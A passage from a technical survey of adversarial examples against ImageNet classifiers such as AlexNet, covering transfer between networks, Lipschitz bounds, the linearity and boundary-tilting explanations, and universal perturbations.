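Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested AlexNet against seven later networks. They first gave a Berkeley copy of AlexNet one more round of training on slightly smaller images, so that all eight networks could take the same input. Their 10,000 photographs, ten from each category, came from the training set, and all eight networks classified every one correctly. They used three untargeted attacks, each of which moves the image along a single direction until the label changes:

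- the gradient-sign attack;
- an attack that follows the raw gradient instead of its signs;
- the hot/cold attack, which lowers the score of the correct category and raises that of the category most similar to it by score.

The gradient-sign perturbations transferred best, mainly between related networks:

| Source | Receiving network | Gradient-sign examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 29.0% |
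| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 27.6% |
| Berkeley's GoogLeNet | Princeton's GoogLeNet | 14.2% |
| Princeton's GoogLeNet | Berkeley's GoogLeNet | 12.9% |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | 8.0% |

Comparing the two GoogLeNets is the closest thing to a test of how starting weights affect transfer on ImageNet. Two groups trained the same architecture on the same photographs, though with different software, and only about one in seven or eight perturbations made for one network also fooled the other. Most perturbations that are just large enough to fool the network they were made for seem to depend on the details of its training run.

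Of the hot/cold perturbations computed on ResNet-152, 9.99% also fooled AlexNet, the highest rate for any pair of networks under the two attacks that don't use signs. Perturbations computed on AlexNet almost never fooled another network.

The size of the perturbations may account for much of this. On a photograph of a tiger shark, the raw-gradient attack needed an L2 norm of about 16 to fool VGG-16 and 166 to fool ResNet-152, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Rozsa and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations, and they assumed that this was why perturbations made on the ResNets transferred better. AlexNet was the least accurate of the eight networks, so its perturbations were probably among the smallest. They also counted every perturbation that changed the label given by the network it was made on, including some that people could easily see.

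Rozsa and colleagues found that accurate networks are harder to fool, which conflicts with Su and colleagues ranking AlexNet first for robustness. The difference probably comes mostly from the attacks they used, because searching along one fixed direction can greatly overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, as it did for GoogLeNet. The transfer rates that Rozsa and colleagues reported still depend on the sizes of the perturbations their attacks produced.

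Su and colleagues also tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of their networks, at several fixed settings of each attack. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources under every attack, and their perturbations transferred well to all the other networks, including AlexNet. Perturbations from most other networks transferred only within their own family. None of the other 17 networks belonged to AlexNet's family, which again suggests that AlexNet's perturbations transfer poorly. For some pairs, transfer was much stronger in one direction. VGG-16's perturbations often fooled Inception-v2, a successor of GoogLeNet, but Inception-v2's seldom fooled VGG-16.

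The repeated gradient-sign attack transferred almost 100% of the time within the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, compared with the 8 to 29% that Rozsa and colleagues found between related networks. But the higher rates came from tests with ε = 0.3, or about 77 of 255 grey levels, roughly five times the size at which Luo and colleagues began to see gradient-sign perturbations. Even the smallest ε in these transfer tests of the repeated attack, 0.1, is about 26 levels, which is still above that size.

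Transfer also depended on the attack. In the untargeted tests, the one-step gradient-sign attack transferred best, followed by the repeated version, which transferred better with fewer steps, and the C&W attack transferred worst. A perturbation fitted closely to the source network leaves little margin if the receiving network's boundary lies elsewhere. Rozsa and colleagues proposed that the gradient-sign attack transfers well partly because it also makes large changes to pixels that hardly matter to the source, some of which may matter to another network.

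*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested how often perturbations made on many ImageNet source networks fooled one target, a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. Perturbations from sources with a high test error or many parameters fooled it less often. AlexNet has both a high error and 60 million parameters, so it would be a poor source. The paper attributes the effect of accuracy to decision boundaries, which it argues must be rather different in inaccurate and accurate networks. It does not fully explain why perturbations from deeper sources transferred less well.

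These ImageNet networks date from 2012 to 2017 and are all convolutional. Their transfer rates may not hold for later designs such as vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them with one another.

### Wrong labels rarely carry over

A targeted perturbation can fool another network without producing the label the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues hand-picked a target label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the correct one. Their optimisation attack produced that label on the source network every time, with changes of about 23 grey levels. The other networks gave the same label for only 0 to 4% of the images, and increasing the changes to about 31 levels barely raised that share.

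In a similar test, *Adversarial Examples* (2018) collected 1,000 adversarial images per attack, made using Inception-v3, and showed them to AlexNet and three later networks. Most of the targeted attacks had transfer rates below 0.5%. Su and colleagues also found that targeted attacks transferred much less often than untargeted ones, even though they counted a targeted attack as successful if the target label was among the receiving network's top five.

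Part of the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer arises because an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 wrong labels. But the wrong labels that different networks give are also correlated. Liu and colleagues tested untargeted adversarial examples made for VGG-16 on other networks. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label in 12 to 40% of cases, whereas labels picked at random from the 999 would agree about 0.1% of the time. Some agreement is expected, because any network that mislabels a terrier is likely to give another terrier breed, but it does mean that an untargeted perturbation often leads two networks to the same neighbouring category.

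To see why distant labels behave differently, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that five networks assigned across a two-dimensional slice of pixel space. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction. The borders of the "anemone fish" region lined up well across all five networks, but farther from the photograph the networks assigned different labels. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in its slice, so a single step along the gradient is unlikely to reach a label chosen in advance, even on the network used to compute the gradient.

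VGG-16's "anemone fish" region also contained a small hole in which VGG-16 gave a wrong label and the other networks did not. A perturbation that ends in such a hole can be very small, but it won't transfer. This may be one reason the smallest perturbations are so specific to their source network.

Targeted transfer becomes much more common when the attack uses several source networks. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four networks, searched for a perturbation that raised the target label's average probability, and tested it on a fifth network. With changes of about 30 levels, GoogLeNet gave the target label for 11% of images when it was the fifth network, VGG-16 for 24%, and the three ResNets for 38 to 46%. Each ResNet had two close relatives among the sources, which probably helped. Untargeted changes of about 17 levels left the fifth network with at most 6% accuracy.

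The ensemble's perturbations also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose network, training data and list of labels the team did not know. The team judged that Clarifai gave labels close to the intended target for 18% of the ensemble's targeted images, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. Directions that lead several networks to the same distant label therefore exist, but an attack on a single network does not favour them over directions that work only on that network.

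### Gradient alignment and the receiving network

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that separates some of these influences. Suppose that both networks are roughly linear near the photograph. An attack limited to an L2 norm of ε then moves the image a distance ε along the source's loss gradient. The effect on the receiving network depends on the angle θ between the two networks' gradients:

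rise in the receiving network's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here g is the loss gradient of the receiving network. The rise is greatest when both networks' gradients point in the same direction (cos θ = 1), as they do when the attack uses the receiving network's own weights.

According to the formula, perturbations can transfer better in one direction than the other. The angle between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network is the source, but ‖g‖ depends only on the receiving network. If both networks need the same rise in loss before their labels change, the one with the larger ‖g‖ is easier to fool with the other's perturbations.

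In a linear approximation, the less a perturbation from another network aligns with AlexNet's own, the larger it must be to have the same effect. DeepFool's average perturbation on AlexNet is about 0.16 grey levels per value, so one from another network with a cosine of 0.02 to it would have to be 50 times as large, or about 8 levels. This is only an illustration, because AlexNet doesn't stay linear over such a distance.

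Liu and colleagues measured the cosines between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found values close to zero. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation that perturbations transfer because they align with weights that different networks share. But near-zero cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size. A cosine of 0.03 would be close to zero but still ten times the chance level. Large transferred perturbations caused far more errors than noise of the same size, so the networks must share some directions in which they are vulnerable.

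Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on images of the digits 8 and 9 and on features of Android apps, some of them malware. They used linear classifiers, other standard methods and small neural networks, and trained source and receiving models on separate data. With the digits, transferred attacks came closer to doing as much damage as direct ones when the two models' gradients were more closely aligned. Among receiving models trained with the same method, those with a steeper loss were easier to fool.

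Attacks generally transferred better from simpler models in these tests. For each method, Demontis and colleagues trained one model with strong regularisation (such as weight decay) and one with little or none. The strongly regularised models were better sources on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the digits. Their loss varied less between training sets, so an attack on them was less likely to exploit quirks of one set.

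This finding doesn't show that AlexNet is a good source just because it has few layers. Demontis and colleagues warned that their complexity measure is valid only for comparing models trained with the same method. AlexNet and ResNet-152 also differ much more than a weakly and a strongly regularised copy of one small network.

### What an explanation must account for

An explanation of adversarial perturbations has to allow for both weaknesses that networks share and weaknesses specific to each network. Enlarged perturbations caused 43% errors on a network trained on entirely different digits, so they don't exploit only the accidents of one training run. Universal perturbations, which work on many photographs at once, also transfer between networks. But AlexNet keeps much more of its accuracy under GoogLeNet's perturbations than under its own, so networks don't all have the same weakness.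 The shared weaknesses could come from common patterns in the training data or from a similar arrangement of features inside the networks.

The part that networks share must also be hard to reach with very small changes. Either low gradient alignment between networks or holes in the decision regions of individual networks would make transfer depend on perturbation size. The steepness of the receiving network's loss only partly explains the asymmetry in transfer. It is the same whichever source an attacker uses, so it can't explain why VGG networks are better sources than others against the same receiving network.

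The difference between targeted and untargeted transfer suggests that networks have fairly similar boundaries around the correct category, with similar neighbouring categories, but much less similar directions towards distant ones. An explanation must still allow for some shared directions towards particular categories, since an attack on four networks can often make a fifth output a chosen distant label.

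## Amplification by layers and local linearity

An adversarial perturbation that changes each of AlexNet's input values by only a grey level or two can change the logits enough to give a wrong category the highest score. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the cause in the layers, each of which can enlarge a change before passing it on. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. A single weighted sum over many inputs adds up many tiny changes, so a network doesn't need to be very deep to be vulnerable.

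### How much one layer can enlarge a change

A rectified layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is its matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If the input changes by r, the weighted sums change by Wr. The rectifier can't make this change any larger. When a value rises from 2 to 5, the rectifier passes on the full difference of 3, but when it rises from −2 to 1, the output rises only from 0 to 1. Therefore:

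‖change in output‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other has a largest singular value of 3, and only a change confined to the first coordinate grows by that factor. ‖W‖ is an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Since each layer's output is the next layer's input, the product of these bounds is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

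For a fully connected layer, ‖W‖ comes directly from the weight matrix. A convolutional layer is harder, because AlexNet's first one, written out as a matrix, would have 290,400 rows and 154,587 columns. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this matrix with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, from broad to fine. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so it turns each wave into a wave of the same frequency and changes only its strength and position. This allows a calculation in three steps:

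1. Compute how strongly each filter passes each frequency.
2. For every frequency, collect these strengths in a small matrix, with a row for each output feature and a column for each input feature.
3. Find the largest singular value of each small matrix, and take the highest one over all frequencies.

A layer that moves its filters several pixels at a time needs wider matrices, because several input frequencies merge into each frequency of its coarser output. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters 4 pixels at a time in both directions, so 16 input frequencies merge into each output frequency. With 96 filters and 3 color channels, each small matrix has 96 rows and 3 x 16 = 48 columns.

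### The bounds for AlexNet

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the calculation for the convolutional layers of another copy of AlexNet, which comes from the MatConvNet software library and has no contrast normalisation.

| Layer | Bound in the 2013 paper | Bound for the MatConvNet copy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 6.78 |
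| Convolution 3 | 7 | 6.54 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 13.39 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 16.09 |
| Product of the convolutional layers | about 15,900 | about 2,510 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | – |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | – |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | – |
| Product of all eight layers | about 790,000 | – |

The two copies differ most in the first layer. This may be because the MatConvNet copy takes pixel values from 0 to 255, and a network with larger inputs can use smaller first-layer weights.

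The figure of 790,000 leaves out contrast normalisation, whose effect depends on the constants in its formula. It also relies on Szegedy and colleagues' mistaken assumption that max pooling can't enlarge a change. Avant and Morgansen (2021) showed in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* that this is true only if the pooling windows don't overlap. AlexNet's windows are 3 values wide and move 2 values at a time, so one value can be the maximum of four windows. A change of size d in that value then appears four times in the output, giving an L2 norm of 2d. AlexNet's three such pooling layers together multiply the bound by 8, to about 6.3 million.

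### What a large bound permits

A bound on how much a perturbation changes the logits can guarantee that no adversarial example lies within a certain distance of a photograph. Leaving contrast normalisation aside, a perturbation with an L2 norm of r changes AlexNet's logits, taken as a vector, by at most 6.3 million · r, and the difference between any two of them by at most √2 times as much. If the highest logit leads the next by 10, no perturbation smaller than about 0.000001 can change the label. DeepFool's average perturbation on AlexNet was 0.25 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or 64 for values from 0 to 255, so the guarantee covers only a tiny fraction of that distance on either scale.

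Szegedy and colleagues stressed that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds would rule them out. To be amplified by the full factor of 6.3 million, a perturbation would have to lie along the direction that the first layer stretches most, the result would have to lie along the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight layers. The rectifiers would also have to remove none of it, and every pooling layer would have to double its size. The calculation does not show that these conditions can be met for any photograph.

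The bound also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the weights and biases in AlexNet's last layer by ten would raise the bound tenfold, but it would also raise the differences between logits tenfold, so the predicted labels and the distances to the decision boundaries would not change.

The bound also does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. It is a single number per network and contains no direction in pixel space, so two networks with the same bound could be vulnerable to entirely different perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not try to explain transfer in their analysis.

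### Tighter estimates

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. It also gave a tighter upper bound than the product of the layers' separate bounds. The method takes neighbouring layers in pairs and calculates how closely the rectifier between them can align the output direction that the first layer stretches most with the input direction that the second stretches most. A rectifier can only pass, shrink or block each value, so the two directions usually stay partly misaligned. If the directions were random and each layer had only one strongly stretched direction, every rectifier would reduce the bound by a factor of about π.

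For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux calculated a simple product of 36.2 million and an improved estimate of 5.45 million. Both exceed the 2013 figure of 790,000 because their copy of the network had different weights. The 5.45 million figure is approximate, since they kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. They also counted max pooling as a factor of 1, so the correction for overlapping windows applies to their figures too.

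Scaman and Virmaux thought the simple product was probably far above AlexNet's true constant, and their tests on very small networks support this. These networks had two inputs, so a grid search could come close to the true value. The overestimate grew with depth. With four layers, the simple product was 33, which is 5 times the 6.6 found by grid search. With ten layers, it was about 19,200, more than 1,000 times the grid search result of 17.

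A more informative measure is how much AlexNet enlarges small changes to an actual photograph. The 2018 paper on convolutional networks measures this for 500 ImageNet images. For each image, the calculation removes from the layers' matrices the values that a rectifier sets to zero or that pooling discards, multiplies the remaining matrices together, and takes the largest singular value of the product. This gives the exact maximum enlargement of a vanishingly small change between the pixels and the last convolutional layer. The results ranged from 0.2 to 1.6, compared with a product bound of 2,510 for the same layers. They were much smaller for images of random noise than for photographs.

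Avant and Morgansen's bound lies between these two kinds of estimate. It holds for every perturbation up to a chosen size around one photograph, and leaves out the rectified values that no such perturbation could make nonzero. They report that it is orders of magnitude tighter than the simple product, and that it gave the largest guaranteed safe distances known at the time for AlexNet and VGG-16.

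Product bounds are also a poor guide to which network is easier to fool. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a bound of about 10 trillion for GoogLeNet, almost 4 billion times AlexNet's 2,510. Yet DeepFool's average perturbation, relative to the norm of the images, was only about 30% smaller on GoogLeNet than on CaffeNet.

Even the exact local calculation doesn't give the best attack. The same paper describes an attack on AlexNet that moved 50 images in the direction their features responded to most, until the label changed. This direction worked better than most random ones. In one example, AlexNet's label changed from "king snake" to "loggerhead turtle". But the perturbations had L2 norms on the order of 1,000 for pixel values from 0 to 255, more than ten times DeepFool's average. A direction that changes the features a lot may raise several logits together,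 and the label changes only when another logit overtakes the highest one.

### The linearity argument, premise by premise

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples form rare pockets scattered all through pixel space, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. One would then lie close to almost every photograph, although random sampling would hardly ever hit it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that no such strange structure is necessary. Their argument has four premises:

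1. A classifier ought to ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input. An ordinary image file, for example, discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range.
2. A weighted sum does not ignore such changes. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight.
3. The L-infinity norm of this perturbation is ε, whatever the value of n. With enough inputs, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the sum.
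4. Neural networks behave much like weighted sums. A rectified linear unit is linear wherever its input is positive, and designers favour such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

If all four hold, nearly linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

Suppose a linear score over AlexNet's 154,587 input values has weights that all have the same absolute size m, and every input value changes by 1/255. If each change has the sign that raises the score, the score rises by 154,587 · m / 255, or about 606m. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √154,587 · m / 255, or about 1.5m. The first perturbation has about 393 times the effect of the second, although the two look equally faint.

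AlexNet shows a similar but weaker contrast. In Maheshwari and colleagues' test, DeepFool's perturbations changed the network's whole output more than 50 times as much as random ones did. Noise can shift that output in many directions at once, so we should expect a ratio smaller than 393.

Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence for the fourth premise comes mostly from small networks. They trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, on MNIST digits. Gradient-sign perturbations with ε = 0.25 made it misclassify 89.4% of the test digits. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed digits with their correct labels, cut this error rate to 17.9%. Training with random changes of +ε or −ε left the rate at 86.2%, as expected from the arithmetic, because such changes barely affect a weighted sum. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full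 pixel range and plainly visible, although the digits stay readable.

For contrast, they tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond to how close the input is to a stored pattern rather than to a weighted sum. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, against 97.6% for the maxout network. It still misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, so its non-linear units reduced unjustified confidence more than they prevented errors.

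Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The maxout and radial basis function networks agreed in 54.3% of such cases. The explanation fits ImageNet less well, because the gradients of the five networks Liu and colleagues studied were only weakly aligned.

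### Tests of linearity on AlexNet

Luo and colleagues tested the fourth premise on AlexNet itself. They took f to be the logit of the correct category, and ε to be the whole perturbation, not the size of a single change. If AlexNet were linear over the whole of pixel space, the perturbation would have the same effect wherever it was added:

f(x + ε) − f(x) = f(ε)

Here f(ε) is AlexNet's response when the perturbation alone is the input image. (A linear function with a constant term would add a fixed offset.) The two sides of the equation were unrelated, so AlexNet is not globally linear.

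Luo and colleagues also tested linearity close to each correctly classified image. They drew a straight line from the original image's logit to the logit at twice the minimum perturbation, and measured how far the actual logit at the minimum perturbation lay from that line. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than the error from assuming global linearity. With larger perturbations, the logit no longer changed at a constant rate, which they attributed to more rectified units falling to zero.

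This supports a weaker version of the premise. AlexNet is close enough to linear along the direction of an attack for the attack's arithmetic to work, and DeepFool's success in fewer than three steps on most images also suggests this. But global linearity had already described the network badly, so an error much smaller than its error may still be large. The test also followed only one direction per image. The 2018 paper found that in the direction AlexNet's convolutional features respond to most, the enlargement drops quickly as the step grows. AlexNet is exactly linear only until the first of its roughly 658,000 rectified values switches on or off, and how far it stays approximately linear evidently depends on the direction.

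### Perturbing the object or the background

In a linear classifier, the effect of a perturbation doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. The weights are fixed, so a change to the sky adds as much to the score as an equal change to a ship, as long as the weights there are equally large. Luo and colleagues tested whether this is true of AlexNet. They computed a perturbation for the whole photograph, then used ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes around objects to split the perturbation into the part inside the box and the part outside, and added only one part at a time.

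The part of the perturbation on the object lowered AlexNet's accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. With only the background part, accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher. The difference was clear even for perturbations too small to see. Luo and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are locally linear in the regions where they recognise an object, and may be non-linear elsewhere. They suggested that this is due to rectified units. An active unit passes on small changes in proportion, while an inactive unit blocks them until its input rises above zero.

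Luo and colleagues never computed a perturbation for the background alone. Such a perturbation might do considerably more damage than the background part of one computed for the whole image. They raised this possibility themselves but relied on the linearity test to settle it, which is indirect evidence. The L-BFGS variant also concentrates its changes on the object, so its background part was weaker to begin with. This can't fully explain the result, because they report the same pattern for gradient-sign perturbations, which are spread evenly.

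### Cropping the perturbed photograph

If AlexNet is linear near a photograph, its response to an adversarial example is the sum of its responses to the object and to the perturbation. Luo and colleagues reasoned that cropping should weaken the response to the perturbation more than the response to the object. AlexNet learned from objects in many positions and at many sizes, so it should still recognise an object after a crop has moved and enlarged it. The perturbation fits particular pixel positions, so moving and enlarging it should make it less effective.

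They tested this by cropping perturbed photographs to the object's box and enlarging the result to AlexNet's input size. Another version averaged three crops, chosen by a program that predicts where people look. The table gives AlexNet's top-5 accuracy:

| Perturbation | Whole photograph | Crop to the object | Three predicted crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| Smallest that works, L-BFGS variant | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
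| Smallest that works, gradient sign | 0% | 72.1% | 66.6% |
| Size 5.3, L-BFGS variant | 11.7% | 54.0% | 49.9% |
| Size 5.3, gradient sign | 8.6% | 52.3% | 49.9% |

Cropping undid nearly all the damage from the smallest perturbations. It weakened the logits' response to the perturbation much more than their response to the object. Removing distracting background can't explain the recovery, since cropping raised accuracy on unperturbed photographs by only 3.5 points.

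With a perturbation of size 5.3, which is still too small to notice, accuracy after cropping was only 54.0% or 52.3%, compared with 81.9% for cropped photographs without a perturbation. A moderately larger perturbation therefore still fools AlexNet on many photographs after cropping, even when the attack ignores the crop. According to the paper's table, the gradient-sign perturbation had to be about 6 times as large to fool AlexNet after a crop to the object, and the L-BFGS perturbation about 14 times as large. The paper's text gives only about 5 times for L-BFGS.

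An attacker who knows the crop can compute the perturbation for the cropped image. When Luo and colleagues did this with their L-BFGS variant, AlexNet's accuracy on the crops fell from 81.9% to 1.8%. Shifting the crop slightly, so that about 12% of it was background, brought accuracy back to 76.8%. They took this as a sign that a system could always counter the attacker by choosing a different crop.

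That holds only against an attack fitted to a single crop. An attacker could instead search for one perturbation that works on average over many crops, just as Liu and colleagues averaged over four networks and produced perturbations that fooled a fifth. Luo and colleagues didn't test such an attack, so their figures show how fragile the smallest perturbations are, but not whether cropping is a reliable defence.

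### Does high dimension make a classifier vulnerable?

The main objection to the linearity argument concerns its second and third premises. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that increasing the number of inputs increases both the effect of the perturbation and the score it has to overcome, so the ratio between the two can stay the same.

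One experiment tested whether extra input dimensions make a linear classifier easier to fool. It compared two classifiers that separate handwritten 3s from 7s, one using the original 28 x 28 MNIST images and the other using the same images enlarged to 200 x 200, which have about 50 times as many inputs. Both sets had a little noise added, and both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 in both cases, so the extra dimensions made no visible difference.

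A short calculation shows what the objection establishes. Again let all n weights have the same absolute size m, let the pixel values vary around their mean with a standard deviation σ, and let c be the correlation between the image and the weights. The score is then c · σ · m · n. The worst perturbation of size ε shifts it by ε · m · n, which is enough to cancel it when:

ε = c · σ

The number of inputs no longer appears in the expression, as Tanay and Griffin said. The remaining quantity, c, measures how closely the image matches the pattern in the weights. A classifier is easy to fool if it relies on weak correlations.

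High dimension does matter indirectly, because it makes weak correlations useful. Suppose that pixel values are independent, that σ is 0.25, and that reliable classification needs a correlation c four times as large as chance typically produces. With 784 inputs, chance correlations are about 0.036, so c must be about 0.14, and a change of 9 grey levels cancels the score. With 154,587 inputs, chance correlations are about 0.0025, so a c of 0.01 is enough, and a change of less than one grey level cancels the score. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the effective number of inputs is much lower than 154,587. Enlarging an MNIST digit adds almost no independent pixels, which is why it didn't make the classifier easier to fool.

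On this reading, a classifier with a large input can rely on weak correlations but doesn't have to. Tanay and Griffin constructed a case in which a linear classifier doesn't rely on them. Their 100 x 100 pixel images had random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the noisy half weights near zero and the other half nearly equal weights. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half towards white, which a person would also see.

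Their third objection is that the adversarial examples for linear classifiers differ in kind from those for deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the perturbation that Goodfellow and colleagues showed for GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. A theory based on linear classifiers should explain this difference, and the linearity argument alone doesn't.

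### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that photographs fill only a thin part of pixel space. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise and appear in neither the training set nor the test set. A decision boundary can separate the photographs correctly and still run very close to them where it extends beyond the region they fill. A small step out of that region then crosses the boundary.

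Two dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that the first value of every input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second value varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.001. A classifier that uses the first value alone has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the data. Now tilt the boundary by giving the second value a weight of 100:

score = x₁ + 100 · x₂

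On ordinary data the second term is typically about 0.1 in size, so the classifier still makes practically no mistakes. But the distance to the boundary is now 1 / √(1 + 100²), or about 0.01. An attacker only has to change x₂ by 0.01. This is tiny compared with the difference between the classes but ten times the normal variation of x₂, so no test on ordinary data would reveal the weakness.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer average. In the example, the angle is over 89 degrees. They showed that tilting a linear classifier along a direction of low variance can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without affecting accuracy. In their experiments, strong regularisation kept the boundary close to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, while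 weak regularisation let the classifier overfit its training data by tilting.

Boundary tilting and the linearity argument overlap, despite the dispute between them. Both allow adversarial examples in a linear classifier, since a flat boundary can be tilted, and both attribute them to weight on patterns that vary little in ordinary images. Tanay and Griffin add the condition that training must have placed weight on those patterns. Their analysis covers only linear classifiers. Applying it to AlexNet is an extrapolation, because AlexNet's boundaries are curved and nobody has an exact description of the region that photographs occupy.

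*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance in the data. The input gradient, which is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, would then stay close to the region of ordinary images. This would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie nearer to that region.

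### The gap between the logits

Bounds and linearity concern only how steeply the logits change. A network might instead be easy to fool because its highest logit is often only slightly above the next one. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes two such explanations.

In one account, called evolutionary stalling, a training image has little further influence on the weights once the network classifies it correctly, so training may leave it close to the boundary. In the other account, adversarial examples come mainly from an inherent uncertainty in networks' predictions, and the fooling rate grows with perturbation size according to the same rule everywhere. A simple rule would follow if small leads were spread evenly, with twice as many images having a lead below 0.2 as below 0.1. Doubling a small perturbation would then double the number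 of images it fools, whatever the network's steepness.

According to the survey, the uncertainty account also includes the claim that more accurate networks are more robust. This agrees with Rozsa and colleagues' results but not with those of Su and colleagues, who used stronger attacks and found that AlexNet resisted them best.

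## Image directions shared across inputs

DeepFool and the 2013 attack compute a separate perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a single "universal perturbation" that changed CaffeNet's label for 93.3% of ImageNet's validation images.

Universal perturbations show that many photographs share some of the directions in which AlexNet is vulnerable. This would be expected in a linear classifier, where one perturbation shifts the logits by the same amounts on every photograph and can move nearly all of them into a single category. AlexNet isn't linear over the whole of pixel space, so its vulnerable directions could have differed completely from one photograph to the next.

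### Building one perturbation for many photographs

A universal perturbation v has to meet two conditions. Its norm must stay below a chosen limit, and it must change the label of at least a chosen share of images. The algorithm builds v from many small DeepFool steps:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training photographs.
2. Add v to the next photograph. If this already changes the label, go on to another photograph.
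3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the perturbed photograph to find the smallest extra step that changes the label, and add that step to v.
4. If v is now over the limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. For an L-infinity limit of 10 grey levels, this means cutting every larger change back to 10.
5. Keep going through the photographs until v fools the chosen share of them.

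A step that fools the network on one photograph can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. It stops at the first perturbation that meets both conditions, which may not be the smallest. The result also depends on the order of the photographs. For GoogLeNet, five different orders produced perturbations with pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built perturbations from 10,000 training photographs, about ten per category, and tried two limits on their size, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 85.6% of the validation images, and the one with an L-infinity norm of 10 fooled it on 93.3%. The rates on the 10,000 training photographs were almost the same, 85.4% and 93.1%, so the perturbations weren't fitted to those photographs in particular.

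A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 has about 4% of the average image's norm and typically changes each pixel value by 5 grey levels. It is roughly 30 times as large as DeepFool's average perturbation on AlexNet. A perturbation that must work on most photographs therefore has to be much larger than one fitted to a single photograph, though people still hardly notice it.

The algorithm also works with fewer photographs. With 500, too few to cover all 1,000 categories, it fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) puts the rate at about 50% for 2,000 photographs. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) builds perturbations from the directions that a network's layers stretch most, and reports a fooling rate of 56% from 16 images in tests on VGG and ResNet networks. Directions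 with a higher singular value didn't always fool the network more often, so here too, the amount of amplification within one layer doesn't reliably predict how well a perturbation works.

*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computes a perturbation without using any photographs. It searches for one that strongly activates CaffeNet's convolutional layers, again with a limit of 10 grey levels. This perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 80.92% of the 50,000 validation images. Much of the information needed to compute a universal perturbation is therefore available from the network's weights alone, though those weights come from training on photographs.

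### Transfer of universal perturbations

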